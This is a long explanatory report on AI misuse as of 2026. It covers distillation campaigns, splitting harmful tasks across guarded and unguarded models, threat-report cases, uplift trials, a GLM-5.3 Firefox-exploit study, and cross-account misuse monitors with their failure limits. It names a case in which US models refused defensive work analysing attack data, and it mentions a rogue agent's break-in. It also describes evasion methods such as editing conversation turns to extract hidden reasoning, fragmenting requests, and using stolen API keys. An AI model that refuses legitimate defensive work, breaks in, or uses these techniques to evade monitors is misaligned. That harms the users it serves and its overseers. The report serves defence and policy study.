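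The timing weakens the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers but doesn't disprove it. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 in June, and 1 July was the date it returned after the government's order took it offline. A company can also add new training examples to a nearly finished model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers complained about the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The US agencies repeated the accusation in September, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

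The bigger disagreement is about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for their progress. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, which argues for sanctions, accepts that the gain from any one distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside.

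Critics also accuse the US companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books. The objection is about fairness and has no bearing on whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

### From copied skills to dangerous ones

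The best-documented claim is that Chinese developers trained models on US models' answers to copy general skills such as coding and reasoning. The claim that these models lost their safeguards in the process is mostly an inference. Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, and in September it said flatly that the safeguards don't transfer.

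This is true almost by definition for filters and account bans, since they aren't part of the model. It is less clear for refusals, because the copying company can train its own model to refuse. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai, one of the accused companies, refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its refusals, whether or not the model learnt from Claude. Distillation lowers the safety floor mainly by making the least guarded models more capable.

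The claim that this training makes weak models more capable of dangerous things in particular is also partly an inference. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a distilled model could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or how it was measured.

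This seems to contradict the chemistry experiment, in which answers about biology helped only a little, but the two may have tested different things. The chemistry experiment used answers about particular subjects, while the campaigns collected large amounts of general reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. Skill at such work could plausibly transfer to hacking, which depends largely on programming and persistence. It is less clear that it would supply the specialist knowledge needed for a chemical or biological weapon.

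There is one reported case of a company directly trying to copy a dangerous skill. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking ability of Claude Fable 5 before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and Z.ai gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

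If Anthropic's account is right, strong safeguards did protect Fable's hacking skills, but Z.ai trained on answers from a model that was easier to copy. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later became the most capable open-weight model for hacking. How much the copied answers contributed is unknown, since Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws.

Military researchers have also used harmless-looking answers in sensitive work. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one case, members of a military cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Summarising code is an everyday request that a model has little reason to refuse. The example shows that the method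 is practical, but GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and the example doesn't show that the method produced a powerful weapon.

### Making answers harder to learn from

Developers can't easily tell when someone is asking a harmless question to train another model, but they can look for signs of large-scale copying. Anthropic uses classifiers to search its models' traffic for patterns that suggest distillation, such as huge numbers of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill. When it is confident that it has found distillation, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It also checks some users' identities and tries to link accounts that belong to the same organisation.

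Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially valuable to a company that wants to copy them. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a method attackers had used to make Claude reveal its full reasoning.

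The US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied material is less useful. A false alarm could give an honest customer a worse answer without their knowing. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't make Claude worse for legitimate customers.

These measures are poorly suited to stopping the attack that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested. It needs far fewer answers than the commercial campaigns, so it would be harder to detect by volume, and it worked with ordinary answers from a model that didn't write out its reasoning separately. The researchers suggest that developers of strong models could reserve some scientific abilities for vetted users, and that developers of open-weight models could try the attack on their own models before release and allow for better teacher models in future. They don't think either measure would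 be enough alone.

Even a company running a large campaign can get around the defences by buying conversations that other people have had with Claude. Some resellers who provide access to US models in China record their customers' conversations and sell them. As Uren points out, students, programmers and hobbyists also pay for this access, so the market doesn't depend on AI companies. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers direct attacks easier to stop than the trade in recorded conversations.

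There are some signs that the defences still work. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same person said the release could slip to 2027 because of new US restrictions, which took effect on 19 November and limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres. It will therefore be difficult to tell how much of any further delay comes from the safeguards.

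On 23 November, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times its size.

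## What recorded misuse and studies with people show

The experiments show that people could get around one model's safeguards by using another. Evidence that anyone does this comes mostly from threat reports, which AI companies publish after they find and ban malicious users.

### Actors who used more than one model

In 2024, OpenAI shut down an influence operation, a campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. The next year, Anthropic exposed an operation on its own platform, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this a striking example of how such actors move between models. The case is unusually well documented because both companies' records support the link, but they don't show whether the ban forced the actor to switch. The actor may have used both companies' models all along, as Axios' *Foreign adversaries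 are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) suggests.

The clearest case of someone switching models because of a refusal involves a defender. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology. *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that US models declined to analyse the attack data because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. We know about this switch because Hugging Face was willing to discuss it, which a criminal would not be.

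Several actors divided work between models, though seldom in the way the laboratory studies describe. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 false headlines, 300 longer stories and 1,500 descriptions of pictures to go with them. Claude can't generate images, so Anthropic thinks the descriptions probably went to other companies' models. The person needed another model for that reason, not because Claude had refused a request. A group that was probably Russian had ChatGPT write instructions for videos, apparently also for use in another model. In both cases, the company inferred that a second model was used from the requests it saw.

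The evidence is weaker still for a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The group also researched how to automate the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether the group did automate it or, if so, which model it used.

A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media in the spring of 2026 broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist had AI agents check findings from different models. Anthropic doesn't say which other models were involved or what each contributed, but the activist seems to have used them more for a second opinion than to get around refusals.

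The recorded case closest to task splitting involves a Russian-speaking malware developer who used several ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. OpenAI believes the developer then put the pieces together elsewhere, but it can't tell whether another model helped. It found no sign that the developer got anything from ChatGPT that wasn't available from public sources.

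The recorded cases involving training are mainly the distillation campaigns, in which AI companies copied general skills to build better products. These cases are good evidence that the method works at scale, but they provide little evidence about whether criminals use it.

Malicious actors' use of several models is therefore well established. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* again described actors who use different models at different points in their work. None of these cases clearly shows a harmful task being split between a strong model and an unguarded one, as happened in the experiments.

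### The part each company sees

That pattern would be hard to document even if it were common. The strong model's developer would see only harmless questions, and if the unguarded model ran on a private computer, no one but the user would see how it was used.

Anthropic often sees an influence operation while its operators are still building it, but not once the material is online. With cyberattacks, other companies may see the part that Anthropic can't. In one case, neither Anthropic nor Microsoft could have given the whole account from its own records. In July 2026, Microsoft described how a group had used hotel wifi to steal data and deliver malware. In September, Anthropic linked the group to Russian espionage and described how it had used Claude to build and run its tools.

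When nobody monitors a model's use, investigators have to find traces of the model in the attack itself. Ukrainian officials did this in July 2025 with malware that they linked to Russian military hackers. As it ran, the malware queried an open-weight Qwen model for its next commands. Investigators could identify the model because these queries went through Hugging Face's servers. That November, Google described the malware as the first it had seen query a language model during a real operation. Investigators would have learnt much less if the hackers had used AI only beforehand, on their own machines, to write the malware.

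Threat reports therefore over-represent people who use monitored models and get caught. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't typical even of the misuse it finds.

Anthropic's records can't show whether people move to another model after Claude refuses them, because Anthropic can observe only those who stay. A person who left for GLM-5.3 after the first refusal looks the same in those records as one who gave up. The following two cases therefore don't establish that refused people generally stay and rephrase. When Claude refused some requests from the operators of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform, they negotiated milder wording and carried on. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants and, when Claude refused, turned to claims from anonymous sources.

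Anthropic also found only one case of malicious use of its most heavily guarded models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and it was a distillation case. All the other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards may have stopped people from misusing Fable, or people may have expected difficulty and switched to another Anthropic model that was easier to misuse.

The reports show that some capable attackers still want hosted models. Anthropic describes state-linked spies, extortion gangs and lone activists who did much of their work with Claude, although *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argued that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on models whose developers monitor and block them. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* also mentions a study of terrorist groups that jailbreak commercial chatbots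 to plan attacks.

Stolen access partly explains this. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. Because the customer pays the bill and the activity appears under the customer's name, a stolen key lowers both the cost of running a hosted model and the risk of being identified. Another group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model. It didn't reach the model, but it evidently thought a better one was worth the effort.

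### Ordinary questions before an attack

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police said the following week that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks while planning the explosion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

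Many people want to know whether fireworks are legal where they live, and a model that refused to tell them would be unhelpful. The same question is more worrying alongside one about explosives, but a filter that judges each message alone can't connect the two.

It is hard to say how much difference ChatGPT made. The man was an experienced soldier who knew about weapons, and a search engine could have answered at least some of his questions. The case also involved one hosted chatbot rather than a combination of models. It does show how little an individual question can reveal about a person's plans.

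### Trials with novices

A randomised trial can answer that last question. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial of this kind with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. They answered questions about the steps in creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Both differences could have been due to chance. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the trial tested only written answers.

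In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble work with viruses. Four of the 77 people who could use AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

So few people finished that chance could easily have produced a difference of five or so, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The result makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks.

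Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio got a very different result with biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so many participants weren't getting the most out of the models. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

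This study covered several models, but it compared having AI with not having it. It therefore can't show how much a second model adds to the first, or whether an unguarded model adds anything to a well-guarded one. Those comparisons would test whether the results of the task-splitting experiments hold for real people.

The two recent trials probably differ because of what their tasks required. An unguarded model can explain a procedure, but laboratory work also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that the model doesn't provide. The claim about the least guarded model should therefore apply most strongly to harm that someone can do entirely from a computer, and less strongly to a biological or chemical attack.

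Hacking is mostly computer work, so one would expect AI to help more there. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helps by whether an attacker became faster, reached more targets or got deeper into them. It concludes that lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, a break-in went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

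These cases have no comparison group, and Anthropic picked the striking ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reported in October 2025 that the groups it banned were fitting AI into their existing work, and that it had found no evidence that its models gave them new abilities. The two accounts are nearly a year apart, and models improved a great deal in that time. They agree on one important point, though, because even Anthropic's cases involved familiar techniques, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software, which AI made less laborious.

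### Would an open Claude Mythos have been a disaster?

The biggest dispute about real-world harm in autumn 2026 concerned GLM-5.3. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, it warned that the consequences could be severe once such abilities spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. These warnings became testable in August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was almost as capable.

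Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, argued a little over a month later that the warnings looked wrong. He saw little public evidence that much had changed. He claimed that if Mythos had leaked in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump in risk. He also thought that people who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm.

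The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, and defenders used that time to find flaws. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) in critical software. If someone had obtained the weights in April, the software's makers would not yet have known about many of those flaws. A quiet September therefore doesn't show that April would have been quiet if defenders had had no head start.

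October brought so many disclosures of critical flaws that some people called it "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous and noted that he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

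Lambert read some of the October news as a sign that the system was coping, because security teams were under strain from finding and fixing so much. He was reluctant to draw conclusions from a large theft at the exchange Binance, because the cryptocurrency industry had a long history of thefts before AI could have contributed.

### How fast GLM-5.3 could use a published fix

On the same day, Epoch AI published an experiment that both sides could cite. It concerned the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its installation on users' computers. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before most people have installed it and work out what was wrong.

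In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model could use only what was public on the day of release. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A single published fix was not always enough for a successful attack. In one attempt, the model found a way to alter the browser's memory, but other protections still blocked it from reading the file, so it had to add further stages. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Firefox's developer, Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

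Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six attacks. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker would need to build a similar setup or get one from somebody else. For a hacker who can copy a working setup, $1,000 is the more relevant figure.

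No provider's safeguards interfered. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

Attempts to attack Google Chrome, which cost about another $100,000, all failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They also don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

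The speed matters because fixes reach users slowly. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which covers attacks that use already published flaws, found a median delay of 19 days for the Firefox fixes it examined. An attacker who needed two days would have had 17 left. Firefox is close to the best case because it updates itself, now about once a week. Software inside companies often takes many weeks or months to fix.

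Lambert called Epoch AI's study a good example of why harm requires several things to go right for the attacker. Someone with a working attack on Firefox still has to set up the malicious page, get the right people to visit it, and make use of whatever it collects. Criminals were already doing all of this with phishing emails, so the obstacles outside AI are much lower for this kind of attack than in a biology laboratory.

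Fasano and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Lambert. They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, while accepting that defenders can use the model too. In July, Saxe had put more weight on the defenders, arguing that they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He added that skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation without AI. His argument is strongest for the most skilled attackers and weaker for less skilled ones, who gain the most from a cheap and capable model.

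### Why there may be few visible attacks

A lack of recorded misuse after a dangerous model is released can mean that the risk is low, that attackers haven't made use of the model yet, or that they have without being detected.

If the risk is low, attackers are limited mainly by the other steps in an attack, and better open-weight models should change little. Investigators who seize criminals' computers should then find AI used mostly for routine chores. Saxe's best evidence for this view is that AI has been able to write persuasive scam messages for several years but has not transformed what attackers do.

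If the harm is merely delayed, attacks should increase some months after each major open-weight release, as people build and share the tools. The increase should appear first in software that is slow to receive fixes. *a year to fix security*, a blog post written after a smaller version of GLM-5.3 came out, also describes the harm as delayed. It describes the remaining time as a chance to use AI to find and fix flaws, and says the hard part is getting the fixes onto people's systems.

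If few recorded cases mention AI because detection is poor, then attacks using open-weight models are already happening and victims are recording them as ordinary break-ins. Total break-ins and losses should then rise, and later investigations should find that open-weight models were used in old attacks. Companies that run hosted models would notice nothing unusual.

Some statistics would fit more than one of these readings. If the number of known vulnerabilities doubled in a year while the share that attackers exploit stayed the same, attackers would be exploiting twice as many, even though the steady share sounds reassuring. The share also wouldn't show whether they used AI.

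Invented numbers show how much a quiet period should change someone's mind. Suppose that in August a person thought GLM-5.3 was equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk. Suppose also that two months without a visible disaster had a 90% chance if the risk was low, and a 50% chance if it was high, because attackers need time and some attacks go unnoticed. After two quiet months, the person should put the chance of low risk at

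0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

That is a modest change from 50%. If a full quiet year had an 80% chance under low risk and 15% under high risk, the same calculation would put the probability of low risk at about 84%. With poor detection, however, a quiet year might be almost as likely under high risk as under low risk, and we would learn very little by waiting.

Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI might happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. Making predictions in advance can help keep people from fitting every outcome to the view they already hold. The paper considers mistakes by developers, model distributors and governments. If such an attack occurs, investigators will need to establish which models were used, including any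 that ran only on the attackers' own computers.

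## Detecting misuse spread over many requests and accounts

When someone splits a task, the strong model's developer receives only some of the parts, mixed in with other users' requests. A filter that checks one request at a time is unlikely to pick them out, because many people with harmless aims ask for the same things. A request for code that copies every file in a folder might come from someone making backups or from someone planning to steal the files. If the wording is the same in both cases, even a better filter of this kind can't tell them apart.

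Brown and colleagues had Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, rate the harmfulness of prompts based on the biology questions from their task-splitting experiments. Some prompts came from questions that strong models refuse, and others from questions they readily answer. The researchers scored the filter by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

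### Judging requests together

Stateful monitoring evaluates a request together with earlier ones. In the version that Brown and colleagues built, the monitor stored up to 30 requests per user, keeping those that the filter had rated most harmful. Whenever a new request arrived, a second model checked whether the stored requests, taken together, suggested that the user was working towards something harmful. If they did, the monitor refused all of the user's requests from then on.

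With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms became much more common when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gain with newer models. All six models caught more split tasks when they monitored requests in sequence. The share caught rose from 69% to 88% for the smallest model and from 81% to 97.5% for Gemma 4 26B. But the sequential monitors were worse than the baseline at spotting injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, so a company would probably need more than one kind of monitor.

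A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account misses a task spread over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that looks across accounts. (Davis Brown led both studies.) It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary filter gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another program turns the request and its context into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers.
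3. The monitor compares these numbers with the average of each existing group of requests. It puts the request in the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries.
4. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or if several moderately suspicious ones from different sessions have collected in its group, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

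The last step is slow but rare, so about 99% of requests had hardly any extra delay.

If the monitor splits one attacker's requests across groups, each group may look harmless and the attack gets through. If it groups unrelated people's requests together, they may look like parts of one attack, and the monitor may block innocent users.

The researchers tested their monitor on an attack in which a weak open-weight model gave GPT-5.2 parts of hacking puzzles in separate sessions. They mixed these sessions with harmless ones from coding and web-browsing agents:

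| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, even a late one. The cross-account monitor did tend to intervene about 30% earlier in an attack than the ordinary monitor. At a stricter setting, it caught 85% of attacks in the heavier traffic while wrongly refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. To catch as many, the ordinary monitor wrongly refused 9% of harmless conversations.

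Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions. The researchers don't think they have solved the problem. Someone who works hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real company probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

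### Why rare attackers cause so many false alarms

Take a service with one million users, 100 of them attackers. Its monitor flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- attackers flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- innocent users flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged users is an attacker. If the company closed every flagged account, it would lose about 111 innocent customers for each attacker it removed. Catching all 100 attackers would hardly improve that ratio. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would improve it far more, because only about 100 innocent users would be flagged alongside the 90 attackers.

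A second check can have a similar effect. If it also caught 90% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users, and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, both checks would flag 81 attackers and about 100 innocent people. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the second check will often flag the same innocent people as the first, such as security researchers who test software.

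Developers often accept false-alarm rates above 1% in tests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to read a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The program detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in records of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text. Running it lowered the model's output by only 0.6% in one test. But the researchers set the false-alarm limit at 5% of harmless records, which could mean 50,000 false alarms for every million harmless records.

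### When the records are identical

Better monitors can make fewer mistakes about a request's purpose, but Sun and colleagues showed in August 2026 that another kind of mistake would remain no matter how good monitors became.

Three accounts each ask a company's AI model for a different piece of code. Each piece is harmless, but together they make a harmful program. One person could control all three accounts and combine the answers, or three programmers who have never met could each need one piece for their own work. The company's records are identical in both cases, down to the order of the requests, so any rule based on those records treats both cases the same way. Allowing all three requests would help the attacker, while blocking any of them would turn away an innocent programmer.

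Analysing the requests more closely doesn't solve this problem. Suspicion scores, summaries, the model's draft answers and even its activations all derive from the same requests, so they are identical too. The company's records don't show who ends up with the answers.

It could still stop attacks by blocking some requests from everyone, and Sun and colleagues worked out the price. To disrupt a task, a monitor has to block only one of the necessary parts, and it does best to choose the part that the fewest innocent users ask for. But it can't tell which request for that part is the attacker's, so it has to block them all. Let D be the number of harmless requests it would have to block to disrupt every task, and B the number it is willing to block. If attackers get only one try, the lowest success rate it can hold them to is

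max(0, 1 − B / D)

Sun and colleagues applied this to their 91 programming tasks, which consist of 365 parts. They gathered 11,393 matched harmless requests for these parts and ran automatic tests to check that each answer did the same job as the attacker's.

D was 1,998, or 17.5% of the matched requests. A company willing to block 1% of the matched requests, about 114, could therefore lower the attackers' success rate from 100% to only about 94%, even if it understood every request perfectly.

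Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies. One was no defence at all, and eight were monitors that a company could build, including an adaptation of the cross-account design described above. The researchers gave the tenth an unrealistic advantage by telling it exactly which part each request would supply. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten stopped the attacks within these limits.

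| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best monitor within both caps | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Buildable monitor that stopped the most attacks | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Adapted cross-account monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor told what each request would supply | 0% | 22.3% |

For comparison, the researchers calculated that if a monitor knew who received each answer, it would stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

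Monitoring worked better when ordinary users kept returning through accounts the company recognised, because the company could then be warier of unfamiliar ones. In the most favourable arrangement, an ideal monitor could stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of the matched requests, but only if attackers got a single try. With two tries, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with sixteen, 92% did.

These results look much worse than those of Brown and colleagues, mainly because the harmless traffic was different. Brown and colleagues used unrelated work, so the parts of an attack could stand out a little, while Sun and colleagues deliberately included harmless requests for exactly the same things as the attack. Real traffic is presumably somewhere in between, but public data can't show where because they don't reveal who combines answers. Sun and colleagues also used synthetic tasks, and they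 present their results as evidence of how monitoring fails, not of how often it fails in practice.

A company that tolerates more false alarms can stop more attacks, so the choice of caps matters too. The lowest false-alarm rate in the cross-account results, 1.47%, is about three times the cap that Sun and colleagues set for unrelated requests, although one is a share of conversations and the other a share of single requests.

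### Who keeps the records

Stateful monitoring requires stored requests, and many business customers don't want an AI company to store theirs. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect on 9 June 2026. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and the system logs each time they do.

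CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft and other companies restricted their own use of the models anyway. Anthropic had already written in August that the rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

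OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another approach, in which customers keep the records themselves, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated monitoring looks for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only what type of problem it found and how severe it was. In September, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and let eligible customers go without storage until the system was ready.

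These systems improve privacy. But under Anthropic's system, the customer's own staff investigate the flags, which works well if a thief has stolen the customer's login but badly if the customer is the attacker. Keeping each customer's records separate probably also makes it harder to notice a single task spread over several customers.

### Finding out who is asking

Sun and colleagues conclude that a company needs evidence from outside the requests, a way to make new identities hard to obtain, or a way to limit what people can do with the answers. None of these measures would let the company see what happens on a private computer. In the researchers' tasks, every part came from the hosted model, so the full set of requests would reveal the attack. If someone does the plainly harmful part on an open-weight model at home, the requests the company receives may look innocent even when it groups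 them correctly.

Identity checks are the most direct way to link accounts. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger checks on identity or payment, and point out that banks already have to verify their customers. Such checks would greatly reduce privacy, because a company would hold people's identity documents as well as their conversations, and a leak could expose both. People without accepted documents would lose access, as would some who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. Identity checks also fail when attackers use somebody else's account, as the French-speaking activist did with stolen API keys, and resellers can put many strangers' requests under one verified name.

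A company could instead charge for new accounts, or make people wait before they can use one fully. Either measure reveals less about users and works best against misuse that needs many accounts. A $20 fee would have added $480,000 to the cost of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February. But someone who needs ten accounts for one serious attack would pay $200, or nothing if an open-weight model can do the whole task. The fee would also keep out some students and people in poorer countries.

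Vetted access helps differently, by separating professionals from everyone else. Anthropic still does this by offering Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models for vetted researchers and partners.

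Once professionals have their own version, fewer people with legitimate reasons ask the public version for sensitive help, so refusing such requests there does less harm. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest this could matter a good deal. In one test on unfamiliar tasks, matched harmless requests outnumbered attack requests by almost twelve to one, and at least 99% of attacks got past every monitor that stayed within the caps. When the two kinds of request were equally common, only 40% of attacks got past one monitor, though this rose to 84% if attackers could try five times.

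This won't work for parts that look like everyday programming, unless a company is prepared to vet every programmer. Applicants also have to say who they are and what they do, and some will be turned down or have to wait, while a person with an equally capable open-weight model doesn't have to apply to anyone. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. It has tried to reduce the burden on everyone else by making the filters on the public version, Fable 5.1, more precise. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws but not to write attacks that use them, and its cybersecurity filters interrupt users of Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often per session than before.

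Vetting can partly replace monitoring. Anthropic normally stores data from Mythos 5.2 for 30 days, but some vetted security customers can keep their existing no-storage agreements until the new system is ready. For those customers, Anthropic relies more on having vetted them than on being able to review their past requests.

### Sharing signals between companies

If someone divides a task between two hosted models, each company has only part of the evidence. The companies could compare what they see, and some already share information about other threats. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

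Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* explains that by February 2026 the Forum's members had shared collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with AI companies that weren't members. In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to help detect distillation. Voluntary sharing lets companies pass on early warning signs too minor for a formal incident report, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

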